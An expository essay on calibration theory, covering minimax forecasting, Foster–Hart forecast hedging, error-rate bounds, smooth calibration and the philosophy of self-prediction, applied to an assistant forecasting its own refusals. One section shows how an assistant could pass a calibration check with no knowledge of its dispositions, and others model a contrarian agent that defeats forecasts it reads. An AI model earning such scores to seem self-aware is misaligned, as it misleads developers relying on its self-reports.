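So far the forecaster has had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the adversary's strategy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, makes this knowledge unnecessary. It applies to two-player games with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player can keep their expected loss to at most v whenever they know the opponent's randomized strategy, they also have a single randomized strategy that keeps it to at most v against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who knew how often their opponent chose each move could always at least break even on average. The theorem implies that some strategy breaks even on average against every opponent, and choosing each move with probability 1/3 does this. In the forecasting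 game, v is 1/k, so the forecaster has a randomized rule with an expected average gap of at most 1/k whatever the adversary does.

To make the gap go to zero, the forecaster can play a series of increasingly long games. In game b, it forecasts in multiples of 1/b and plays b³ + b² rounds. After B games, it has played about B⁴/4 rounds, and the expected total of its errors is at most about B³/3. The average gap is then at most about 4/(3B), which shrinks toward zero as B grows.

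The argument depends on the outcome being independent of the current random draw. The adversary may know the forecaster's rule and the exact probability of each possible forecast, but not which forecast was drawn. Otherwise the chance of the event would depend on the number the forecaster was about to state, and the forecaster would have no single probability q to compute. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* notes that picking a forecasting scheme at random each day makes no difference if nature responds to the number drawn. The contrary sequence would then keep the score at 1/4 or above, so forecasts that the agent can read require a different kind of guarantee.

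A company could meet this condition by keeping the forecast for the current request, and the random seed used to draw it, from the instance of the assistant that acts. The assistant could still know the forecasting program and read a log of every past forecast.

### A procedure simple enough to run by hand

Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart note in *Calibeating* that the same is true of minimax proofs of related results. Searching for the strategy directly would be impractical, because even in a three-round game with 11 possible forecasts, a forecaster that looks only at past outcomes has 11⁷ deterministic strategies, or about 19 million. Researchers have since found many explicit procedures, and the one in Foster and Hart's 2021 paper is probably the simplest.

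The forecaster uses the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. For each value, it tracks the error, which is the observed frequency of the event after that forecast minus the forecast. The error is positive if the event has happened more often than forecast, and it is set to zero if the forecaster has never used the value. In each round, the forecaster does the following.

1. If any value has an error of zero, it states that value.
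2. Otherwise, the error at 0 must be positive and the error at 1 must be negative. The forecaster goes up the list to the first value with a negative error. The value just below it has a positive error.
3. It picks one of these two neighbors at random, with probabilities that make their errors cancel on average. If the errors are +0.75 and −0.5, for example, it picks the lower value 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.

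Here is one possible run with N = 4, in which the forecaster tries unused values from the lowest up. The opponent is an agent that knows the procedure and the record but not the current draw. It tries to be contrary by acting whenever the probability-weighted average of the possible forecasts is below 0.5.

| Round | Possible forecasts | Drawn | Agent acts? | New error at drawn value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
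| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | +0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No | −0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | No | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.25 | Yes | +0.75 |
| 7 | 0.25 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.5 | Yes | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | −0.17 |
| 9 | 0.25 (18%) or 0.5 (82%) | 0.5 | Yes | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | −0.10 |

The agent wins the first five rounds because the forecasts are predictable, and K is then 0.68. In round 7, the average forecast is 0.4, so the agent acts, but the forecaster has drawn 0.5. This raises the frequency of action at 0.5 to one half. From then on, the forecaster gives 0.5 in almost every round, and the agent acts in about half of those rounds. K falls to 0.37 after 10 rounds, and its expected value after 1,000 rounds is about 0.005. If the agent had seen the 0.5 in round 7, it would not have acted, and the error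 at 0.5 would have stayed at −0.50.

Foster and Hart prove that, against any opponent, the expected average gap is eventually no more than 1/(2N), or 0.125 in this example. No procedure restricted to these values could guarantee less, because if the agent acted with probability 1/8 each time, every possible forecast would be off by at least 0.125.

They call the method forecast hedging because it makes new errors tend to cancel old ones. They also consider "forecasting" a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", since the procedure works by offsetting past errors without really predicting what will happen next.

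### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually measure progress by the total error after T rounds, which is T times the average absolute gap. In Hart's proof, k can be about the cube root of T, so the total error is at most a constant times T^(2/3). The constant is small enough to guarantee an expected average gap of at most 0.05 after 8,400 rounds and at most 0.01 after about a million.

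An adversary can force a total error of order √T by flipping a fair coin. The forecaster can do no better than to say 0.5 every time, and the number of heads will typically differ from T/2 by an amount proportional to √T. For two decades, nobody could narrow the gap between this lower bound and the upper bound of T^(2/3).

Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, explain why better adversaries were hard to find. Suppose an adversary divides the game into T^(1/3) stages and raises the probability of the event a little in each one. A forecaster that reports the true probability in each stage ends up with a total error of order T^(2/3), because random deviations build up separately at every forecast value. But a forecaster that always predicts the overall average has a total error of only order √T. Forecasters can also offset past errors with deliberately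 wrong forecasts. If the event has followed forecasts of 0.5 less than half the time, and the forecaster knows that it will happen next, forecasting 0.5 again lowers the total error.

Qiao and Valiant's adversary counters both tricks. If too many events have followed forecasts of 0.5, it raises the probability of the event to 0.75, so that further forecasts of 0.5 tend to increase the error. They call this sidestepping. If the total error becomes large, the adversary repeats whichever outcome keeps the forecaster from removing more than half of that error. They used these techniques to prove that an adversary can force a total error of order T^0.528.

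Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, improved both bounds. They studied a game, adapted from one of Qiao and Valiant's, in which two players fill a row of cells with plus and minus signs. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, then puts either sign in it. The signs represent forecast values at which errors have built up in one direction or the other. They showed that a good enough strategy for erasing signs gives a forecaster with a total error below T^(2/3), and they found such a strategy, though they didn't work out how far below T^(2/3) the error falls. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an adversary that ignores the forecasts.

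Two papers from 2026 built on this. The forecaster of Dagan and colleagues was another existence proof, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) supplied an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*.

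The table shows what the exponents would mean for a million forecasts if the constant factors were all 1.

| Bound | Total error | Average gap at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from Hart's proof | T^(2/3) | 0.0100 |
| Best explicit guarantee, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.6629 | 0.0095 |
| Best lower bound, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.5439 | 0.0018 |
| Earlier lower bound, Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 0.0015 |
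| Lower bound from coin flips | T^0.5 | 0.0010 |

The true exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. The recent improvement in the guarantee is a theoretical advance, but at this scale it makes almost no practical difference, and constant factors could easily outweigh it.

Other measures of calibration allow faster rates. For squared gaps, which K also uses, *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) reports a bound of roughly T^(1/3) on the total, so the average shrinks roughly as T^(−2/3). This version of the measure uses the probabilities with which the forecaster chooses each number, not the numbers it draws. For smooth calibration, which treats nearby forecasts almost alike, the exact rate is known. Forecasters could already keep the total error to order √T, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proved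 that none can do better, using proof ideas that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra partly developed. The adversary in the proof makes the event more likely when it has happened more often than forecast, and less likely when it has happened less often, so the forecaster incurs some error whenever it tries to correct its record.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster and Hart's procedure requires no knowledge of the subject being forecast. A clerk who has never read a request to the company's assistant can use it to forecast refusals from only a running tally of past forecasts and refusals. The clerk's forecasts will be about as calibrated as the grid of values allows, even if the developers change the refusal policy every week without telling anyone. An assistant that followed the same procedure would earn a good calibration score without knowing anything about its own dispositions.

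Like the assistant in the first section that always forecast 0.4, the clerk is calibrated without being informative, but it doesn't need to know the overall refusal rate, which that assistant had to know. If the assistant refuses 40% of requests at random, the clerk's forecasts will settle near 0.4 and its Brier score will approach 0.24. A forecaster that could tell the two kinds of request apart would score better, so the clerk's ignorance would worsen its refinement score, R, but not K.

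Foster and Hart suggest that forecast hedging might help explain why so many well-known forecasters are well calibrated. When the website FiveThirtyEight gave events a 10% chance, for instance, they happened 9% of the time across almost 108,000 forecasts. Foster and Hart argue that calibration is easy to achieve, so finding it shouldn't be surprising, but they don't claim that these forecasters hedge deliberately. They also note that people judge such forecasters on accuracy as well as calibration.

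Making the test harder doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain forever. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast fails a check on just those days. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any list of such checks that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a randomized procedure that passes all of them on every sequence. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out. The forecaster's past forecasts will always fit the data in the long run, but this gives it no ability to foresee what comes next.

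In the same year, Sandroni proved a more general result that covers tests unrelated to calibration. Suppose a test looks at a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes and then passes or fails the forecaster. Suppose also that anyone who reports the true probabilities will pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then there is a randomized procedure that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence, without knowing what generates the outcomes. The proof has the same structure as Hart's. A forecaster that knew the adversary's random strategy could pass by reporting the true probabilities, and a version of the minimax theorem then implies that a single strategy works against every adversary. Keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among such tests is itself such a test.

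Sandroni's theorem assumes that the forecaster has unlimited computing power. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that exploits this assumption. Some sequences of outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails any forecaster that doesn't assign a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. A forecaster that knows how nature generates the sequence passes easily, but an ignorant one would have to factor large numbers, which is thought to be infeasible for ordinary computers. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This seems relevant to a language model with billions of parameters that passes a calibration check.

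Another way around the theorem is to compare forecasters with each other. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed if one of them knows the true probabilities. But Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found that if neither knows them, both can pass with false forecasts.

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score suit these comparisons well. Foster and Vohra point out that they are much less useful for judging a single forecaster, because nobody knows the best possible score. A Brier score of 0.24 could mean that the assistant knows little about which requests it will refuse, or that its refusals are close to random. If an outsider with access to the same requests scores 0.10, the refusals were predictable and the assistant failed to predict them.

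## Forecasts the agent sees before it acts

The Foster–Vohra guarantee requires the forecaster's random draw to stay hidden until the agent has acted, so it doesn't cover forecasts the agent sees before acting, even if they are drawn at random. One such forecast is the probability of refusing that a language model states just before it handles a request.

Suppose the forecaster uses the simple procedure from the previous section, with the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, against the contrarian, which acts only when it reads a forecast below 0.5. After trying each value once, the forecaster draws 0.25 with probability 40% and 0.5 with probability 60%. The agent always acts when it reads 0.25 and never when it reads 0.5, so the errors at these values stay at +0.75 and −0.5, and the forecaster never changes its probabilities. The calibration score K settles at 0.4 × 0.75² + 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.375.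 When the draw was hidden from the agent, the expected score fell to about 0.005 after 1,000 rounds. Other probabilities can't bring K below 0.25, the usual minimum against the contrarian.

Foster and Hart compare the problem to a game in which playing at random stops working once the opponent can see the player's move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random doesn't protect you from someone who sees your hand before choosing theirs.

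### Pooling nearby forecasts

In 2018, Foster and Hart proposed changing the calibration test because the ordinary score treats forecasts of 30.01% and 29.99% as unrelated. In their example, it rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Scored separately, both forecasts look badly calibrated, but across all 300 days it rained on 90, or 30%.

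Smooth calibration pools such forecasts using a smoothing function Λ(q, p). This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a round with forecast q receives when someone checks the forecast p. The weight is 1 when q = p. One example is the tent function,

Λ(q, p) = max(0, 1 − |q − p|/δ),

which falls in a straight line from 1 at p to 0 at a distance of δ. For each round t, with forecast p_t, the test computes a weighted frequency of the event and a weighted average forecast over all rounds s:

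ȳ_t = Σ Λ(p_s, p_t) y_s / Σ Λ(p_s, p_t)

p̄_t = Σ Λ(p_s, p_t) p_s / Σ Λ(p_s, p_t)

Here y_s is 1 if the agent acted in round s and 0 if it didn't. The smoothed score is the average of |ȳ_t − p̄_t| over all T rounds. If Λ gave weight only to forecasts equal to p, the smoothed score would equal the ECE with each forecast value in its own bin.

The weights must not change too abruptly. Moving q by a distance d may change the weight by at most L × d, for some constant L. For the tent function, L is 1/δ, so a larger L allows a narrower tent and a stricter test. Ordinary bins don't meet this condition, because two almost identical forecasts can fall on opposite sides of a bin edge.

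If the forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 against the contrarian, the agent acts after every 0.49 and never after 0.51. Each forecast is therefore off by 0.51, and K is 0.51², or about 0.26. With a tent of width δ = 0.1, smoothing at either forecast gives the other a weight of 0.8. The two errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel, leaving a smoothed gap of 0.51 × (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.057. The table shows how the result depends on the tent's width.

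| Forecasts | Tent width δ | Weight on the other forecast | Ordinary gap | Smoothed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.057 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| 0.4999 and 0.5001 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

A narrow enough tent exposes any particular pair of forecasts, but a forecaster who knows the width can move the pair closer together.

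Alternating like this only works against the contrarian, but Foster and Hart's theorem covers every possible agent. For any ε > 0 and any L, there is a forecasting procedure whose smoothed score is at most ε after enough rounds, whatever the agent does and whichever smoothing function with constant L or less the tester uses. The procedure uses only a fixed number of recent rounds, and its forecasts all lie on a finite grid. It is also deterministic, so an agent that knew the procedure and the record could work out each forecast in advance and would gain nothing by seeing it.

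### Using the forecast to predict the outcome

Foster and Hart build the procedure from online linear regression, which predicts each outcome as a weighted sum of known quantities, or features, with weights fitted to earlier rounds. Their version has an average squared error at most slightly higher than that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Unusually, it uses the forecast itself as a feature.

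In the simplest case, the features are p and w(p), where w is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that picks out some range of forecasts. For each candidate forecast p, the regression produces a prediction H(p). Since H is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that H(p) = p for some p, and the forecaster states that number.

Suppose the forecasts in the range picked out by w had been too low on average. Adding a small multiple of w(p) to each forecast would then have reduced the squared error. But p + √ε × w(p) is also a weighted sum of the features, so by the regression guarantee it can beat the actual forecasts by only a small amount, ε:

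average of (y − p)² ≤ average of (y − p − √ε w(p))² + ε

Expanding the right-hand side and canceling gives

average of w(p)(y − p) ≤ √ε.

Subtracting √ε × w(p) instead shows that the average can't be far below zero either. The argument works for any outcomes y, including those an agent chooses after reading p. The full procedure includes many functions w as features, to cover all those a tester might use.

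Weak calibration requires this average to be small for every such w. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced it in 2004 and showed that a deterministic procedure can achieve it. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) also credits an independent proof to Vovk and colleagues. Perdomo later applied their method, defensive forecasting, to forecasts that influence outcomes. Foster and Hart prove that weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent, though with different values of ε and L. They consider the smooth version easier to interpret.

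### Hedging for certain or on average

In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart derive ordinary, weak and smooth calibration from a single principle, forecast hedging. Let G(p) be the total past error at p, positive if the agent has acted more often than forecast. The forecaster wants

G(p) × (y − p) ≤ 0,

so that the new error offsets the old ones.

If the test pools nearby forecasts, G is continuous. The forecaster can then use the same search as Perdomo's algorithm to find a p that meets the condition whether or not the agent acts. When a forecast covers several probabilities at once, a version of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this simple search.

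If the test treats each value separately, G can jump from positive to negative between neighboring values, and there may be no p that works for both outcomes. The forecaster then draws one of several values at random so that the condition holds approximately on average. The minimax theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities for this draw exist. An agent that sees the drawn value can make the condition fail by responding to each value separately. In the example at the start of this section, the errors per round were +0.75 at 0.25 and −0.5 at 0.5. The contrarian acts after 0.25 and doesn't act after 0.5, so the product is positive in both cases and the new errors add to the old ones.

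The same paper introduces continuous calibration, which implies both weak and smooth calibration. It divides each forecast among several bins, in proportions that change continuously with the forecast, so a forecast of 0.49 might count mostly toward a bin centered on 0.5 and partly toward one centered on 0.4. A single deterministic procedure makes the calibration error go to zero for every such set of bins. Unlike the 2018 procedure, it doesn't need ε and L to be specified in advance.

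Fixed points can be much harder to compute than minimax strategies. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that a weak calibration algorithm that stayed fast as the number of dimensions and the required precision grew could be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria quickly. Most researchers think no algorithm can do that. Binary search quickly finds the required point when an assistant forecasts only its probability of refusal, but computation could become a problem if it has to forecast a long list of possible actions together.

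### What a pooled forecast is worth in a single case

A user can safely treat perfectly calibrated forecasts as true probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states this as a theorem for every decision task. Conversely, forecasts that every user can safely treat this way must be perfectly calibrated. Smooth calibration does not provide this guarantee.

Suppose the company sends a request to a human reviewer whenever the assistant's forecast of refusal is at least 0.5, and the assistant refuses exactly when it reads a forecast below 0.5. If the forecasts alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, the reviewers receive every request the assistant would have answered and none that it refuses. The company would do better to choose which requests to send by tossing a coin. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a similar example,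 in which a person who trusts forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% takes an umbrella on every dry day and leaves it at home on every rainy one.

The company can't even tell from the smoothed score that something is wrong. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, compare a predictor whose forecasts are always slightly on the wrong side of one half with one whose forecasts are always slightly on the right side. Both have tiny smooth calibration errors, but someone who decides by whether the forecast is above one half will always be wrong with the first and always right with the second.

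Both papers suggest adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. If the company adds a number drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, a forecast of 0.49 ends up at 0.5 or above 45% of the time, and a forecast of 0.51 ends up below 0.5 equally often. The company now makes the right choice 45% of the time instead of never. More noise would bring this closer to 50%, but would also blur forecasts that were informative. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the loss from trusting the noisy forecasts, compared with the best possible reinterpretation of them, is at most proportional to

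σ + (smooth calibration error)/σ,

where σ is the largest amount of noise added in either direction. This favors setting σ near the square root of the smooth calibration error. Hartline and colleagues find a similar square-root relationship for ECE and prove that no method of adjusting individual forecasts can guarantee a better rate. The company would have to keep the noisy number from the assistant, since a contrarian that read it would contradict that number too.

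Foster and Hart are more positive about pooled forecasts. They point out that a user near a decision threshold has little reason to prefer either action and might switch gradually from one to the other as the forecast rises. Such a user needs only the forecast's approximate value. This seems right for someone who has no other way to tell the requests apart, but the contrarian's action on each request is certain once it has read the forecast. Even with gradual switching, the company can do only about as well as if it knew just the overall refusal rate, which is near 0.5.

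Pooled forecasts are more useful for decisions about many cases at once. A company that wants to know how many of the next 1,000 requests will need a reviewer can correctly plan for about 500. For a company whose threshold is 0.7, the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 doesn't matter, because both forecasts lead to the same decision. In the slides *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics*, Hart (2018) sums up the benefit of smooth calibration for forecasting as "nothing good", since it only makes the test easier to pass.

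### When the agent is not an adversary

The impossibility result shows only that no forecaster can guarantee ordinary calibration against every agent that reads its forecasts. A particular assistant need not act to make its forecasts wrong, and developers can measure how it responds to them. If the response function f stays the same, the observed frequency after a forecast p approaches f(p) as that forecast is repeated. The lowest long-run K that any forecaster can achieve is therefore the minimum of (f(p) − p)² over all forecasts p.

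| Agent | Smallest gap between f(p) and p | Lowest long-run K |
|---|---|---|
| Mild conformist: f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | 0, at p = 0.4 | 0 |
| Perdomo's example: acts 1 point more often than forecast up to 0.5, 1 point less often above it | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weak contrarian: acts 60% of the time after forecasts below 0.5, 40% otherwise | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Contrarian | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent with a continuous response has a self-consistent forecast, so it can be calibrated in the ordinary sense by always stating that forecast. An agent can still be calibrated if f has a jump. For example, an assistant that refuses 30% of the time after forecasts below 0.5 and 80% of the time after higher ones is calibrated if it always states 0.3 or always states 0.8. Ordinary calibration is impossible only if f jumps from above the diagonal to below it and never meets the diagonal. Even then, the weak contrarian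 can keep its error to 10 percentage points by always forecasting 0.5.

Developers don't need to know f to find a self-consistent forecast. Foster and Hart show that when an agent has a fixed, continuous response, a smoothly calibrated procedure eventually makes nearly self-consistent forecasts in most rounds. Because the response is continuous, nearby forecasts lead to similar behavior, so large errors in opposite directions can't cancel as they did for the contrarian. For the mild conformist, the gap between f(p) and p is half the distance from p to 0.4, so if the average gap is 0.01, the forecasts are on average 0.02 away from 0.4.

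The theorem doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the procedure will find if there are several. For the strong conformist, the guarantee allows forecasts near any of the three. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small ordinary score when the response is continuous but extremely steep, unless the tester uses a very narrow tent.

### From forecasts to equilibria

The same reasoning applies to several agents that forecast one another. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only their own. In a correlated equilibrium, players can also coordinate through private signals about which action to take, as long as nobody can gain by taking a different action. For example, a driver at a red traffic light does best to stop if the drivers facing green will go.

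In 1997, Foster and Vohra studied players who each make ordinary calibrated forecasts of the others' actions and choose a best reply to their forecast. Across all the rounds in which a player makes a particular forecast, the others' actions match it on average, so the player could not have gained by switching to a different action in all those rounds. Over time, the frequencies of the players' joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, even though play in any single round may be far from an equilibrium.

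Foster and Hart obtain Nash equilibria by having all the players use the same deterministic, smoothly calibrated forecasting procedure. In each round, the procedure forecasts every player's strategy. Each player then chooses an approximate best reply that varies continuously with the forecast.

1. Smooth calibration implies that g(c) is close to c in most rounds, just as it did for a single agent with a continuous response.
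2. Because g is continuous, g(g(c)) is then close to g(c).
3. The strategies g(c) are therefore approximate best replies to themselves, which makes them an approximate Nash equilibrium.

For any ε > 0, the players can choose the procedure and their replies so that, in the long run, play is within ε of a Nash equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of rounds. In those rounds, no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs. The result depends on leaked forecasts because all the players act on the same forecast, which must remain smoothly calibrated when they do.

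The players have to agree on the forecasting procedure before they start. In Foster and Vohra's version, each player can use a different procedure, but the result is only a correlated equilibrium. Hart calls this trade-off a "law of conservation of coordination", meaning that some coordination is needed either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

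## Agents that reason about their own choices

So far, the forecaster and the agent could have been two separate programs, linked only by the response function f. But a person deciding whether to accept a job finds out what they will do by working out what they should do, so the same reasoning produces both the forecast and the choice. A language model that reasons about a request before answering it could do the same.

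*Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that deciding, like predicting, gives people a view of their own future, but that this view is based on their reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. In its example, a volunteer learns that neuroscientists will use a brain implant to make them take a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can predict the walk without having decided to take it. Philosophers have long disputed whether someone can predict and decide at the same time.

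### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) separates two versions of this claim. On the weak thesis, people choosing between options can't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, they can't give the options any probabilities at all. If the strong thesis is right, an assistant can't coherently believe that it is 70% likely to refuse a request while still deciding whether to refuse.

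Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both defended the strong thesis with arguments about bets. Spohn's argument from 1977 goes roughly as follows.

1. A person's probability for an event shows in their betting rate, which is the ratio of price to payout at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If $7 is a fair price for a bet that pays $10 when it rains, their probability of rain is 70%.
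2. Whether a person will bet on their own act depends only on the net gain (the payout minus the price), because they can make sure that they win.
3. Bets with the same ratio can have different net gains, so no ratio separates the bets they would accept from those they would refuse.
4. People therefore have no betting rates, and so no probabilities, for the acts they are choosing between.

Suppose a diner would need more than $4 to switch from white wine to red. A bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if they order red nets them $5, so they should buy it and order red. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same ratio of price to payout, 2/3, but nets them only $2, so they should turn it down.

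Rabinowicz replies that premise 2 holds only if the diner is certain to follow through. If they might order white after all, they could lose the price of the bet, so the price matters too. But a diner who is certain to act rationally, and who knows which choice is rational, has to give the other choice a probability of 0. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would then contradict the weak thesis.

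Levi tries to derive this certainty rather than assume it. Suppose a person values option a at 10 and option b at 6, and someone offers them a bet that costs P and pays 5 if they choose a.

| Option | Value with the bet | Value without the bet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 15 − P | 10 |
| b | 6 − P | 6 |

At any price below 5, the best plan is to buy the bet and choose a, and at exactly 5 it is still as good as any other. The fair price therefore equals the payout, which gives a betting rate of 1. This means the person must be certain of choosing a, so by the weak thesis, b is no longer an option. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, which leaves the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their options.

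Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to buy the bet and choose *a* without being willing to buy the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but would not want to accelerate if they might fail to change lanes. Levi (2007) answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that a person who is deliberating controls both parts of the plan. Someone who doubts that they will carry out one part is treating that act as outside their control, and is no longer deliberating about it.

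This answer protects the calculation, but the argument still depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) gives an example in which the two differ. Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after placing a bet that paid a million dollars for doing so, because the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. James Joyce, another critic of Levi, likewise concludes that probabilities for one's own acts are not incoherent just because they are hard to measure.

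Hájek also points out that even someone who is certain to choose rationally may need time to work out which option is the rational one. Until they do, several options remain possible. Every real computer program is in this position too, because it can't derive all the consequences of its information at once.

Levi's final position, which is narrower than the slogan, is that people can assign probabilities to their options, but these probabilities are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation and must not be used to calculate which option is best.

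### Measuring the forecast without changing the choice

Rabinowicz considers a bet that a person forgets as soon as they have placed it. Such a bet gives them no new motive, so it could measure the probabilities they assign to their future choices without changing those probabilities. It can't work for a choice they are making right now, because they have no time to forget the bet. For a language model, a sealed forecast comes close to this kind of bet.

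The other is a commitment to trade a bet at a fixed price without knowing whether one will have to buy or sell it. Suppose a person thinks they are 70% likely to order red wine, and a bet on red pays $1. At a price of 60 cents, they expect to gain 10 cents if they have to buy and lose 10 cents if they have to sell. If they judge the commitment by the worse of these two expected results, they will accept only a price of 70 cents, which matches their probability. They also have no extra reason to order either wine, because they don't know which side of the bet they will be on. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about which side they will be on.

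Spohn also argued that probabilities for one's own choices have no useful role, since people choose the option they like best however likely they are to choose it. Rabinowicz replies that people can save time by giving less thought to unattractive options they are unlikely to choose. Hájek adds that banning these probabilities would also rule out probabilities for other events. If you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, then you can't have a probability that she will worry without having a probability that you will go to Iraq.

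In some decisions, the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices affect which option looks best as it deliberates. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man believes that Death has correctly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As he leans toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better, and the reverse happens as he leans toward Damascus. Hájek describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which a deliberator repeatedly raises the probability of the options that currently look best. If the man adjusts in small enough steps and the two cities are otherwise equal, he settles at a probability of one half for each, where neither looks better.

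Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. If a credence is defined as a disposition to bet, as Frank Ramsey defined it, then a deliberating agent has no credences about its current options. But a phone assistant that tracks its owner's habits could supply the missing probabilities, and one could count the owner and phone together as a single agent.

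Liu and Price find that both sides agree on a more important claim, which Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis. Under this thesis, a rational agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do while it is deliberating. Joyce considers it always fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. An assistant that leans toward refusing because it has just forecast a refusal makes this mistake, though it may still be well calibrated.

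### Believing whichever forecast one likes

J. David Velleman argued that agents may sometimes believe whichever forecast they like. Fernandes illustrates his view in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks that people want to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin's other motives are nearly balanced, expecting to do either one is enough to make her do it. If she knows this, she can believe either forecast without risk of being wrong. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and he holds that her decision is the belief she adopts.

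Tamsin's response function has f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so both forecasts are self-consistent. Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, studies the general case of a person who knows f and also knows their own credence p. They therefore know that the chance of the event is f(p). A rational person's credence should equal the known chance, so p must equal f(p). When f has several fixed points, this condition doesn't determine which one to believe. The standard Bayesian rule of updating on new evidence doesn't help either, because the person would need evidence that already included how they were going to respond to it. Reaber also considers rules such as believing the fixed point closest to one half, but two fixed points can be equally close.

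When a forecast influences the choice it predicts, this changes what counts as evidence for it. A weather forecaster can collect evidence for rain before saying anything, but Tamsin, deciding whether to go to bed, has evidence only for conditional statements such as "if I expect to go to bed, I will". She can use it to rule out forecasts that would prove false, but not to choose among those that would prove true. A record of what she did on other nights shows which forecast she usually adopts, so an outsider can use it to predict her, but it doesn't show that a different forecast would have been wrong.

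The freedom exists only where behavior responds strongly to the forecast. The mild conformist from earlier has only one self-consistent forecast, and any other would be wrong. Velleman accepts such limits. If Tamsin knew she was glued to the armchair, she would not be free to believe that she was going to bed.

Fernandes objects that a self-fulfilling belief is justified only after the person has formed it, so that justification can't be a reason to form it. For example, a boy named Carlo has noticed that he always gets whatever he believes he will get for Christmas, because his mother finds out what he believes and buys it. Even if he knows how this works, he has no grounds for believing he will get a toy bear rather than any other toy until he already believes it. A calibration test can't show whether Carlo was justified in adopting his beliefs, since they come true either way.

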